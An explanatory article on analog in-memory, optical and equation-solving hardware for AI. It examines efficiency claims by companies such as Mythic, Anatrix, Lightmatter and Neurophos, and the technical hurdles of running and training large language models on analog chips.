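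Mythic ran out of money in November 2022. It had raised $165.2 million, according to *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022), and its head of engineering wrote that the funding had ended "before we could get to revenue". Investors revived the company four months later with $13 million, bringing the total to $178 million (*Mythic revived*, 2023). In December 2025, under new management, it raised another $125 million, which makes $303 million by these figures. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gives a total of only "more than $175 million", which probably leaves out some of the earlier funding.

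When Mythic announced its new funding, it said that its current design reaches 120 TOPS/W and that one multiply-accumulate takes 17 femtojoules. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so 17 femtojoules works out to 118 TOPS/W. The 120 TOPS/W figure therefore appears to cover only the multiply-accumulates, not the rest of the chip. That figure is 27 times the B200's peak efficiency at 8 bits and 13 times its peak efficiency at 4 bits.

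Mythic puts its energy-efficiency advantage over a GPU at a factor of 100 "including memory transfers", which implies that the GPU achieves 1.2 TOPS/W. A GPU could well be that inefficient when memory transfers limit it, but a comparison that counts those transfers should also count the energy used by everything around the analog array.

The factor of 100 looks like a target. Three months after the funding round, Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) announced that Mythic had chosen Microchip's flash cells for its next generation of chips, which are "targeted to be up to 100 times more energy-efficient" than GPUs. Microchip makes the cells on 40 and 28 nm processes and says they can store up to 8 bits each and keep their data for ten years.

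Mythic's boldest claim, based on internal benchmarks, is that its chips produce up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs when they run a model with a trillion weights. Such a model would fill about 12,500 of its 2022 chips, so the benchmark was presumably a simulation. Amdahl's law also makes the number hard to believe. For a 750-fold gain, everything that Mythic hasn't improved would have to account for less than 0.13% of the GPU's energy, but Mythic says matrix multiplication makes up 95% of the arithmetic, which leaves 5% for other operations.

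Since then Mythic has moved towards combining analog and digital computing. In May 2026 it bought Videantis, a German company whose digital processor designs have gone into more than 25 million chips. Mythic (2026) presents the purchase as a step towards a "hybrid" platform, and *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) also describes it as combining the two kinds of computing. The change makes sense if the digital steps between layers limit the whole chip, as they did on IBM's chip.

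Mythic and its first large customer, Honda, plan to develop a chip for cars together and expect to test prototypes in vehicles in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In *How it works*, Mythic invites companies to evaluate a chip called the M1 and describes a 0.7-watt building block. It repeats the hundredfold claim but gives no measurements.

TetraMem, a Silicon Valley company that uses resistive memory, has made smaller promises but has working silicon. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* reports that the company has manufactured its MLX200 chip on a 22 nm process and completed the first tests. TetraMem planned to send out evaluation samples in the second half of 2026 and is aiming at voice processing, wearables and always-on sensors. The announcement gives no figures for efficiency or accuracy. TetraMem has also finished a prototype with the memory manufacturer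 SK hynix, according to Geekweek's *Nowy chip obiecuje szybsze przetwarzanie przy niższym zużyciu energii*. The two companies say the work is beyond a proof of concept.

EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton University, uses capacitors instead of resistive cells. When the company introduced itself, it had $21 million in funding and promised up to 20 times the performance per watt of existing digital chips, according to Joshi in *Encharge Recharges In-memory Compute*. Its team had already built several prototypes. Le Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that one capacitor design used less energy than their phase-change chip and was faster for its area. But that design had to keep its weights in a separate memory and load them as needed, and the energy figure for its tile doesn't include the energy this takes.

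In 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA awarded EnCharge and Princeton $18.6 million, ExecutiveBiz reports. The money came from OPTIMA, a $78 million programme that also supported the IBM–Micron chip. EnCharge was then preparing its first chip for sale, and the grant funded work on the next version, including tests that run complete workloads.

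## Running and training large language models on analog hardware

The largest network in IBM's tests, the speech recogniser, had 45 million weights. The largest language models have about a trillion weights, and an analog machine needs cells for all of them. The table shows how much silicon this would take at the densities of the chips that Narayanan and colleagues compared. The last column assumes dies of 840 square millimetres, about the largest that manufacturing equipment can print.

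| Memory | Weights per mm² | Area for a trillion weights, mm² | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash, IBM–Micron | 5.0 million | 200,000 | 240 |
| NOR flash, Mythic | 420,000 | 2.4 million | 2,800 |
| Phase-change, IBM, 64 tiles | 103,000 | 9.7 million | 12,000 |
| Phase-change, IBM, 34 tiles | 67,000 | 15 million | 18,000 |

A data centre could fit 240 dies, since one of Nvidia's current racks holds 144 (72 GPUs with two dies each). With phase-change chips, a single copy of the model would need as much silicon as 80 to 120 such racks.

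GPUs store the same model much more compactly. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, a trillion weights take up 563 GB. Four B200s with 192 GB each could hold them and have 205 GB left for the KV cache.

The analog machine would therefore have to save enough energy or time to justify the extra silicon. At the flash tile's measured efficiency, the multiplications for one token would use 0.48 joules, compared with about 14 joules for a GPU that reads every weight for a single user. They would take at least 17 microseconds, the time one chip needs to go through its 48 stacked layers of cells. A real machine would be slower, because each layer of the network must wait for the one before it and signals must travel between hundreds of chips.

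The model would also need retraining or correction for noise. Büchel and colleagues report that off-the-shelf language models don't reach 4-bit performance on analog hardware.

### Taller stacks and mixtures of experts

In the IBM–Micron design, the flash cells take up about 0.25 square millimetres, while the circuits that drive and read them take up 5. Shrinking these circuits would therefore increase the density. Narayanan and colleagues suggest replacing the prototype's large SRAM buffers with much smaller ones and its programmable controller with a simple fixed one.

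Taller stacks would help too, because all the layers of cells share the same converters. With 192 layers instead of 48, and circuits of the same size, a trillion weights would fit on about 60 dies. But only one layer in each stack can work at a time, so the minimum time per token would rise from 17 to 69 microseconds.

DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*. The hardware would still have to hold all 671 billion, because the next token may need any of them, and that would take about 160 IBM–Micron dies. The energy per token would fall to 0.018 joules, an eighteenth of what it would be if every token used all the weights.

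A GPU saves energy in the same proportion when it serves one user. But with many users, a mixture of experts makes the GPU less efficient, because different tokens need different weights and fewer tokens share each reading of a weight. By the earlier estimate, a B200 matches the flash tile's efficiency when about 54 tokens share each reading. If tokens spread evenly over DeepSeek's weights, the GPU would have to process almost 1,000 tokens at once to do so. Mixtures of experts therefore strengthen the case for analog chips.

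In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts tolerate noise better than others. Chowdhury (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, proposes running the noise-sensitive experts on digital hardware and the rest on analog hardware. The method maintained accuracy under analog errors in tests with two open models, DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE.

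### Why attention is harder than a fixed layer

In the attention step, a language model calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It stores the key and the value in the KV cache. To compare a new token with the earlier ones, it multiplies the new query by every stored key, which gives each earlier token a score.

Suppose the query is (2, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their scores are 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, here 88% and 12%. If the tokens' values are 10 and 20, the result is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2. (Real models use much longer lists and scale the scores down first.)

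Both multiplications would suit a crossbar if the keys and values stayed the same, but in attention the chip has to write a new key and value for every token. In a fixed layer, the chip writes the weights once and then only reads them while the model is in use, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains.

Frequent writing wears out many kinds of memory. If a KV cache has room for 1,024 tokens and the model produces 1,000 tokens per second, each cell gets a new value about once a second. After 12 days, a phase-change cell would reach a million writes, the most that Syed and colleagues tested. Flash is even less suitable, because the IBM–Micron chip must erase a whole block before writing new values. Narayanan and colleagues intend such chips for the fixed layers, with the KV cache in ordinary memory.

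Writing each new key and value to analog cells also introduces new errors. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) finds that some tokens in the cache are more vulnerable to noise than others. It proposes protecting those tokens with digital hardware and leaving the rest in analog cells.

The scores create a further problem because their number grows with the length of the text. Ulmann and colleagues warn that converting them all to digital numbers creates a bottleneck at the ADCs. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a separate copy of the attention step with its own keys and values. The 144 heads produce about 147,000 scores for each new token when the cache holds 1,024 tokens, and would produce 18 million if it held 128,000. The fixed weight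 tables in the same layers produce about 83,000 outputs per token, however long the text is.

Softmax is also awkward for analog circuits because it needs the total over all tokens before it can calculate any token's share, and those tokens may be spread across many arrays. Xu and colleagues note that softmax and the KV cache can offset much of what a crossbar saves elsewhere.

### Attention with gain cells

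*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that avoids several of these problems. It stores keys and values in gain cells, which each hold a number as the voltage on a capacitor. Separate transistors pass a current that depends on this voltage, so reading the cell doesn't drain the capacitor. The chip can also rewrite the cell in nanoseconds without much wear.

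The circuit keeps only the latest 1,024 tokens, an arrangement called sliding window attention. Each head works as follows:

1. The chip empties the capacitors that hold the oldest token, which takes 5 nanoseconds. It then spends 10 nanoseconds charging them to represent the new token's key and value, with eight possible levels for each number.
2. It sends the query to the key cells as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds, with 16 possible lengths. Each cell passes current for as long as its pulse lasts. The cells that hold one token's key share a wire, and the total charge on that wire is the token's score.
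3. A small circuit on each wire turns the charge into a new pulse. More charge makes a longer pulse, up to 15 nanoseconds, and a negative charge produces no pulse.
4. The new pulses go directly to the value cells, whose currents add up to the weighted sum of the values.
5. A counter measures the result as one of 16 levels and adds a plus or minus sign.

The whole process takes about 65 nanoseconds. The pulse circuit in step 3 replaces softmax and handles each score separately, so no circuit has to add up all the scores. Leroux and colleagues cite evidence that a similar function works as well as softmax in models with up to 7 billion weights.

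No ADC has to read the scores, but converting analog results to digital is still partly a bottleneck. Voltage loss along the wires limits each array to 64 × 64 cells, so a head needs 16 pairs of arrays, each covering 64 tokens. Each pair produces 64 partial results, which counters digitise and digital adders combine. That makes 16 × 64 = 1,024 readings per head, and reading the 1,024 scores as well would have doubled this number. The counters are simpler than ordinary ADCs, but the number of readings still grows with the window.

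The capacitors also leak. In the simulated silicon cells, the voltage decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so 63% of it is gone after that time. In the accuracy tests, each of GPT-2's 12 layers was assumed to take only the 65 nanoseconds of the attention step. At that speed, the model would produce 1,024 tokens in 0.8 milliseconds, and the oldest entry would lose about 15% of its value.

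A complete model would be much slower. At 1,000 tokens per second, the window covers one second, and the silicon cells would lose all their stored values long before it ended. Transistors made of oxide semiconductors leak about a thousand times more slowly. With them, the model could run at about 1,300 tokens per second with the same decay as in the simulation. The design therefore needs oxide cells to run at any realistic speed, unless the chip keeps refreshing its capacitors.

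### What Leroux and colleagues tested

Leroux and colleagues haven't built the circuit. They simulated single 28 nm silicon arrays and used the results in a separate simulation of the language model. They started with GPT-2's 124 million published weights and retrained the model to work with the lower-precision numbers and the replacement for softmax.

Adding the cells' uneven response to voltage then raised the model's perplexity to 1,757 before any adjustment. (Perplexity measures uncertainty, and a value of 1,757 is like guessing among that many equally likely tokens.) An algorithm reduced the perplexity to 21 by adjusting the scale and offset of each head's inputs and outputs until their averages and spreads matched those of the earlier model. The table gives the average accuracy on six language tests after all training, along with results for GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 1.5 billion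 weights.

| | Published model | Software model trained from scratch | Gain-cell model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.0% | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 55.1% | 50.2% | 51.7% |

Leroux and colleagues attribute the gap between their models and the published ones to shorter training, because the software models they trained from scratch also fall short. That is plausible, but the smaller gain-cell model had the advantage of starting from the published weights.

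GPT-2 also does too poorly on the tests for them to show much damage. On a test with two answer choices, every version of the smaller model scored between 50% and 53%, hardly better than chance. The damage is clearer on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.2%. No test sequence was longer than the 1,024-token window, so the simulated cells never had to replace an old token with a new one.

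### The savings on attention

Leroux and colleagues calculate that their design would be 100 times as fast as an H100 at attention and use 70,000 times less energy. In the abstract, they round the energy saving down to four orders of magnitude. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) claimed five in the abstract of an earlier preprint, based on a 90,000-fold saving over the RTX 4090, a GPU for home computers.

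One attention head would use 6.1 nanojoules per token. About two-thirds of that goes to digital control and routing, so better analog cells alone could reduce it by at most about a third.

The comparison is especially unfavorable to the GPUs because they ran a very small job, attention for 12 heads and one token at a time. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values for these heads take up 3.1 megabytes. Reading them from HBM4 would take about 77 microjoules by Ma and Patterson's figures, while a 70,000-fold difference implies that the H100 used about 5,200 microjoules. So most of the GPU's energy must have gone to something other than reading the keys and values.

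If the GPU used energy only for memory traffic, the analog design would use about 1,000 times less energy. If the GPU also stored its cache in 3-bit numbers, as the analog design does, that factor would drop to about 200. The analog design would be about 14 times as fast as an H100 limited only by its memory bandwidth. These gains are still large, and they would last when a GPU serves many users, because each user has a separate cache that the GPU must read separately.

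The gain for a whole model depends on how much of its memory traffic comes from the cache. For GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, the cache accounts for about 13% of the traffic, so eliminating it would cut the total by only that much. For Llama 3 8B with 128,000 tokens, the cache is slightly larger than the weights, so the total would fall by about half. Leroux and colleagues accept that large overall savings also require better hardware for the rest of the model.

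A long cache would take up a lot of space. Leroux and colleagues estimate 0.5 square millimetres per head, including the digital circuits. At that density, the 128,000-token cache of Llama 3 8B would need about 33,000 square millimetres, or 39 of the largest dies, for each user. In their most optimistic estimate, smaller cells in 12 stacked layers would reduce this to about 200 square millimetres, excluding the digital circuits.

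Both area estimates assume oxide cells, but the energy figures are for simulated silicon cells. A silicon cell of that kind measures 3.9 by 4.9 micrometres, according to the preprint's supplement, about 19 times the area assumed for the larger oxide cell.

### Physical foundation models

Because analog cells are so hard to rewrite, another option is to make the weights permanent. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building an entire trained model into a physical object. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-5, that people use for many tasks. Permanent hardware made little sense when each task needed its own network. Wright and colleagues argue that it makes more sense now that one model can do many jobs, and that manufacturers could release new hardware about once a year along with new models.

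Permanent weights save space because the chip doesn't need circuits to change them. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which rewritable cells are more than ten times as large as read-only ones. Smaller cells also allow shorter wires, which use less energy and carry signals faster.

Taalas already builds a model into a digital chip, but Wright and colleagues want physics to do nearly all of the computation. Their main example is a long glass tube with a microscopic pattern inside. The weights are small variations in how strongly each part of the glass bends light. Pulses of light carry the input through the tube, and the pattern mixes them. The pulses are intense enough to change how the glass affects them, which provides the non-linear steps that a neural network needs between its multiplications. Detectors at the far end read the output.

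The table gives their rough estimates for one pass through the model, which for a language model would normally produce one token.

| Weights | Size of glass | Energy, glass | Energy, GPUs | Time, glass | Time, GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 100 µJ | 1 J | 100 ns | 25 ms |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 mJ | 1 kJ | 1 µs | 25 ms |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 mJ | 1 MJ | 10 µs | 25 ms |

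The glass has a greater advantage with larger models because light doesn't use a fixed amount of energy for each weight it passes. Most of the energy goes into making pulses intense enough to trigger the non-linear effects. Wright and colleagues assume that this energy grows with the cube root of the number of weights, so a thousand times as many weights need only ten times as much energy. A 1-kilowatt limit on the light in the tube determines the time, since delivering 100 microjoules at that power takes 100 nanoseconds.

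Nobody has built such a tube or produced a detailed design. Wright and colleagues describe their cost estimates for the surrounding equipment as "probably not even accurate to within an order of magnitude". They also assume that very little light escapes, which becomes less certain as the tube gets longer.

Much of the predicted gain may not need analog physics. Wright and colleagues cite a digital chip design that builds a language model's weights into the chip's metal wiring. Its designers expect it to be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. For a trillion weights, the glass is predicted to be 10,000 times as efficient. If both predictions hold and their baselines are similar, the glass would be only ten times as efficient as the digital chip. Wright and colleagues leave a proper comparison with permanent digital hardware to future work.

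An electronic version could be made in existing chip factories, but Wright and colleagues think the energy lost in the wires of a very large crossbar would probably grow with the fourth power of its width. Doubling the width would then multiply the loss by 16 but the number of weights by only four.

Training would also be difficult. The developers would have to simulate how light moves through the tube to choose the pattern, and the finished tube would never match the simulation exactly. They could add a small digital network to correct for the differences, but if every tube came out slightly different, each would need its own correction. The proposal also leaves open whether the hardware should use attention or something better suited to the physics.

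Developers replace their leading models within months, so a new tube could be out of date before it left the factory, like the model in Taalas's HC1. The yearly cycle that Wright and colleagues assume looks too slow for a company that competes on having the best model. It is more reasonable for a camera or a household robot, where an older model may be good enough for years. Adjustable digital circuits around the tube could also adapt it to new tasks.

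Wright and colleagues acknowledge that frequent replacement would produce a lot of waste, but they point out that a device made mostly of glass would be easy to melt down and recycle.

### Why training is harder

Analog hardware could save even more energy in training than in inference, if training worked on it. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog training could be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as training on GPUs. But training demands much more from the memory cells than inference does.

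Training on each example takes three steps, which require about the same amount of computation. The forward pass calculates the output. The backward pass sends the error back through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to it. The update then changes each weight by a small amount proportional to its input multiplied by its error.

A crossbar can do the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. For the backward pass, the chip applies voltages to the columns and reads the rows. For the update, it sends pulses along the rows and columns at once, and a cell changes only where two pulses meet. If a digital chip did the updates at the usual speed instead, a third of the work would get no faster, and by Amdahl's law training could become at most three times as fast.

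Each training step changes the weights very little. Leroux and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.0006, which is roughly the most their method can change a weight in one step. If a cell has 35 distinguishable levels for weights between −0.8 and 0.8, the levels are 0.047 apart, and a weight would need 78 such changes in the same direction to move by one level.

Real cells also respond unevenly. A pulse meant to increase the conductance often changes it by a different amount from one meant to reduce it, and the difference depends on the cell's present state. Suppose an upward pulse adds 0.01 × (1 − weight) and a downward pulse subtracts 0.01 × (1 + weight). At a weight of 0.5, an upward pulse adds 0.005 and the next downward pulse subtracts about 0.015, so the weight falls by 0.01 when the two should cancel. After 100 such pairs, it is down to about 0.06. The cell gradually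 loses its learned weight in this way, even when the training examples require no net change.

An error during training changes the weights, so even a small bias can build up over thousands of updates, whereas an error during inference affects only one answer.

Training also wears out analog memory cells more than inference does. Leroux and colleagues trained some versions of GPT-2 for 13,000 steps, with about 2 million tokens per step. An analog chip that updated its cells after every token could change each cell up to 26 billion times in such a run. Collecting the changes digitally and applying them once per step would reduce this to 13,000 updates per cell, but the digital work would limit the gain in speed.

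### The Tiki-Taka algorithms

Tiki-Taka, a family of training algorithms that IBM researchers introduced in 2020, uses the uneven response. It gives each weight a fast analog cell, which collects the changes from individual examples, and a slow one, which holds most of the weight.

The fast cell starts at its balance point, the conductance at which upward and downward pulses have equal effects. The algorithm treats this point as zero. When different examples call for moving a weight in opposite directions, the pulses alternate and the uneven response pulls the cell back to zero. When the examples call for the same direction, the cell moves steadily away from zero. At regular intervals, the chip reads the fast cells and passes a small part of their values to the slow cells. The slow cells therefore receive fewer changes, and those changes reflect what many examples have in common.

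A second version keeps a digital running total for each weight. The chip adds each reading of the fast cell to this total and sends a pulse to the slow cell only when the total passes a threshold. This averages out much of the noise.

Both versions need an accurate measurement of each fast cell's balance point. If the measurement is slightly off, the chip reads a small change where there is none and repeatedly passes it on to the slow cell. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* corrects this by storing every change with the opposite sign in alternate periods and reversing it again when the chip reads the cell. Real changes keep their correct sign, but a constant error adds to the weight in one period and subtracts from it in the next, so it cancels.

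Using two cells per weight would make the capacity problem worse. A trillion weights already need 10 to 15 million square millimetres in IBM's phase-change chips, and the extra cells would at least double that area. NAND flash is much denser, but it can't replace the phase-change cells because it can't make small changes to individual cells without erasing a whole block.

Experiments with physical cells have used much smaller networks. In *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, IBM researchers trained a network of about 200,000 weights on phase-change cells, while a digital unit collected the weight updates. The network recognised handwritten digits with 97.7% accuracy, within 0.6 percentage points of the software version. They trained larger networks only in simulation. A trillion-weight model would have five million times as many weights as the network trained on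 physical cells.

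## Optical, thermodynamic and equation-solving analog computers

The analog memory chips measured so far are at best a few times as efficient as a GPU at its peak. Claims of a hundredfold or thousandfold gain mostly concern other analog machines, which solve equations with feedback circuits, multiply with light or draw random samples from electrical noise. Such a figure can be accurate and still mean little for AI, because today's models may rarely need the task being measured, or the GPU in the comparison may be running badly tuned software. Some figures also leave out the converters and memory around the analog core.

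### How a circuit solves equations

The small layer from the first section turned the inputs 4 and 5 into the outputs 13 and 15. An equation solver works in the other direction. It starts from the weights and the outputs and finds the inputs, which means solving two equations:

**2x + y = 13 and 3y = 15**

*Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays* (Sun, Pedretti and colleagues, 2019) showed how a crossbar can solve such equations. The cells store the weights as conductances in the usual way, but currents go in and voltages come out, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains. In one example, 1.3 microamperes enter the first column and 1.5 enter the second.

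An amplifier connects each column to a row. If more current enters the column than the cells carry away, the amplifier raises the voltage on its row, and the cells carry more. The circuit comes to rest when the two currents match in every column. The row voltages are then 0.04 and 0.05 volts, which stand for 4 and 5. (In a real circuit, the voltages come out with the opposite sign.)

A short calculation imitates the process. In each round, it raises each unknown by a quarter of the amount still missing from its equation.

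| Round | x | y | Missing from first equation | Missing from second equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.69 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 4.92 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 4.04 | 4.98 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The circuit makes these adjustments continuously and for all the unknowns at once. A digital chip usually solves *N* equations by elimination, which takes about *N*³ ÷ 3 multiply-accumulates (MACs), or 700,000 for 128 equations.

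The circuit doesn't work for every table of weights. If the 2 in the first equation were −2, raising *x* would increase the missing amount, and the voltage would climb until the amplifier reached its limit.

*Memristive Linear Algebra* (2024) calls it unfair to say that an analog device solves a matrix equation in one step, because it needs several operations to reach the answer. The chip also has to store all *N*² entries of the *N* × *N* matrix before it can start.

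Ulmann and colleagues prefer to measure an analog computer's effort by the length of the path its voltages follow, because a faster circuit settles sooner but does the same work. By that measure, analog and digital machines can solve the same problems in polynomial time, meaning effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An analog machine could still be a thousand times faster, but only through better engineering.

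### Precise answers from imprecise cells

An analog solver on its own is accurate to perhaps 1%. Iterative refinement improves the answer by solving the same equations again for the remaining error.

Suppose every answer from the solver is 5% too large, so it returns 4.2 and 5.25 instead of 4 and 5. Putting these values back into the equations gives 13.65 and 15.75, which are too high by 0.65 and 0.75. The solver uses these errors to work out how much to subtract from each unknown. The right amounts are 0.2 and 0.25, but the solver again overshoots by 5% and gives 0.21 and 0.2625. Subtracting them leaves 3.99 and 4.9875, which are only 0.25% too low. Each further round reduces the error by another factor of 20.

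The check in the middle has to be precise, or the error won't shrink. In *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017), a digital processor does this check and the analog memory does the rough solving. A later experiment with this method solved 5,000 equations using 998,752 phase-change cells.

Zhong Sun's group at Peking University used analog circuits for both parts and published the result in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. Ulmann and colleagues, including Sun, describe the techniques behind such solvers. Bit slicing, which splits a number across several cells, makes the multiplications in the check precise enough.

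According to NetEase, a Chinese news site, the group inverted 16 × 16 matrices at 24-bit precision. Inverting a matrix means finding a second matrix that turns the first one's outputs back into its inputs. When the group solved equations, the relative error fell to about one part in ten million after ten rounds, so each round cut the error roughly fivefold.

Some equations are too sensitive for this method. One example is *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.01*y* = 2.01, whose solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. If the cell for 1.01 holds 1.02, the first answer is *x* = 1.5 and *y* = 0.5, and each round only halves the error. If the cell holds 1.004, each round makes the error one and a half times as large.

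A common remedy is to add a constant to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the equations less sensitive to errors but changes them slightly. *RePAST* (2022) applied this in simulation to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices on 4-bit arrays. More than 99% of the test cases reached 16-bit accuracy within 18 rounds.

### The basis of the thousandfold claim

NetEase reports that the solver beats a single core of a high-end GPU on 32 × 32 matrices, and that on 128 × 128 matrices its throughput is more than 1,000 times that of top digital processors. The group's experiment, however, used 16 × 16 matrices.

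In Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), the team says its approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency, and the article says the speed depends on future improvements. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* presents the thousandfold speed-up as already achieved, in a comparison with the H100 and AMD's Vega 20 GPUs on signal processing for wireless networks.

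The baseline can't have been a fully used GPU. Inverting a 128 × 128 matrix takes about 128³ = 2.1 million MACs, or 4.2 million operations. The B200 can do 75 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second, with 24 significant bits, the same precision as the analog result. At that peak rate, it could invert one such matrix every 56 nanoseconds on average. A machine a thousand times faster would have to finish one every 56 picoseconds, which no single analog array could do.

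*We wouldn't build a GPU today*, an essay on specialised hardware, calls 50% of the advertised rate "okay" for real programs and 70% "great". At those rates, a GPU would still process one matrix every 80 to 112 nanoseconds. A thousandfold lead is more plausible if the GPU receives one small matrix at a time, because most of its arithmetic units are then idle. But a mobile base station has many matrices to invert at once, and a GPU can process them together.

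Larger arrays are also difficult to make, partly because of the limited yield of resistive memory and the errors of its devices (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *BlockAMC*, divides the matrix into blocks instead. Splitting the unknowns into two halves replaces one large problem with three half-size problems and two multiplications, but the machine first has to calculate an adjusted version of one block.

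### Anatrix's AX100

The Chinese company Anatrix has turned the Peking group's research into a chip, the AX100. Global Times reports that the company finished the design in October 2026 and that the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. IT之家's *世界首颗：单次矩阵方程求解时间小于 100 纳秒，国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* adds that the chip drew about 80 milliwatts. All these figures come from Anatrix.

At 80 milliwatts, 100 nanoseconds of work takes 8 nanojoules. Neither report says how many equations the chip solved in that time, and the number makes a large difference to its efficiency:

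| Equations | MACs by digital elimination | Energy per equivalent MAC, fJ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,400 | 5,900 |
| 64 | 87,000 | 92 |
| 128 | 700,000 | 11 |

Murmann gives 75 fJ as the energy of a digital 16-bit MAC on a 28 nm process. At that figure, the AX100 would use less energy than a digital solver's arithmetic only if it solved more than about 68 equations at once. The digital solver also uses energy for memory and control, so the true threshold is probably lower.

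In its wireless comparison, Anatrix reports that for 128 × 128 matrices the chip has 20 to 207 times the throughput of existing digital chips and GPUs, and 27.6 to 61.3 times their energy efficiency. The highest throughput gain is about a fifth of the thousandfold gain that the university group projected for matrices of the same size.

The company also tested the chip on AI training. Ordinary training uses how steeply the error changes with each weight. Second-order training also uses how that steepness changes, so it can take longer steps where the error changes smoothly. Calculating those steps requires solving matrix equations.

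IT之家 reports that the second-order method reduced the resources needed to update the weights by 92% (a factor of 12.5) for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, with 2.93 million weights, and by 56% (a factor of 2.3) for a transformer with 2.72 million. IT之家 attributes these savings to the method, which a digital chip could also use, so they don't show how much the analog circuit contributed.

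Developers of large language models mostly train them with methods that don't require solving such equations, and running a finished model doesn't require it either. Second-order training, which does require it, would also make the chip rewrite its cells repeatedly. Writing one tile of IBM's 64-tile phase-change chip can take 130,000 times as long as the AX100 takes to solve an equation. Resistive memory may be quicker to write, but solving equations faster saves little time if the chip spends most of its time writing them into its cells.

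Robotics is a more natural use, because robots have to solve equations continuously as they move. Anatrix reports speed increases of 150% to 500% for complete motion-control and planning algorithms.

Anatrix describes the AX100 as the world's first fully integrated chip of its kind, but Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues (2026) have a strong competing claim in *A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator*. Their chip, which stores its numbers in SRAM instead of resistive cells, has two 64 × 64 arrays with amplifiers and converters on the same silicon. It tracked a rocket's trajectory and controlled robotic arms. Sun is also a co-author of that paper.

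### Multiplying with light

In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent an input. The fraction of light that a modulator lets through represents the weight, so the light that emerges represents their product. A detector adds up the products by turning all the light that falls on it into a single current.

The first output of the small layer used earlier has inputs 4 and 5 and weights 2 and 1. A modulator can't pass more light than it receives, so the machine divides the weights by 4. A beam of brightness 4 passes through a 50% modulator, and a beam of brightness 5 passes through a 25% one. The detector receives 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 units, and multiplying by 4 gives 13.

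The light crosses the modulators almost instantly and loses little energy, but the machine still needs electronics to set the brightness of the beams and convert the detectors' currents into digital numbers.

Lightmatter, an American start-up, described a working optical processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran standard networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, with accuracy close to that of digital chips. The company reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 TOPS/W, a little over half the H100's 1.4 at 16 bits.

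Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Nature* in September 2025, avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital. Small LEDs represent a list of numbers, a modulator applies the weights, and detectors add up the results. Analog electronics then apply a non-linear step and set the LEDs for the next round. The loop repeats until the numbers stop changing, and only the final values need converting to digital.

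Microsoft's prototype held 256 weights at a time, enough to classify very simple images. The company's figure of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a much larger machine. The loop also suits only networks that settle on a stable answer, and today's leading language models don't work that way.

The table keeps the measured and projected figures apart and gives Nvidia's chips at their peak rates.

| Machine | Precision | TOPS/W | Basis |
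|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 16-bit | 0.8 | Measured |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 | Specification |
| Microsoft | 8-bit | 500 | Projected |
| Nvidia B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 | Specification |
| Neurophos | 4-bit | 235–470 | Projected |
| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit | 9 | Specification |

Neurophos, a Texas start-up, plans a chip that would do 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 1 to 2 kilowatts, about ten times the rate of Nvidia's Rubin. Jacobs explains in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that the company has made its modulators about 10,000 times smaller than standard ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 array of them occupies about 25 square millimetres and runs at 56 billion cycles per second.

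One such array would perform 112,000 trillion operations per second, so reaching the advertised rate would take about four arrays. Jacobs reports that only one fits on the first-generation die and that the planned product is a double-size design, which leaves a factor of about two in the advertised rate unexplained.

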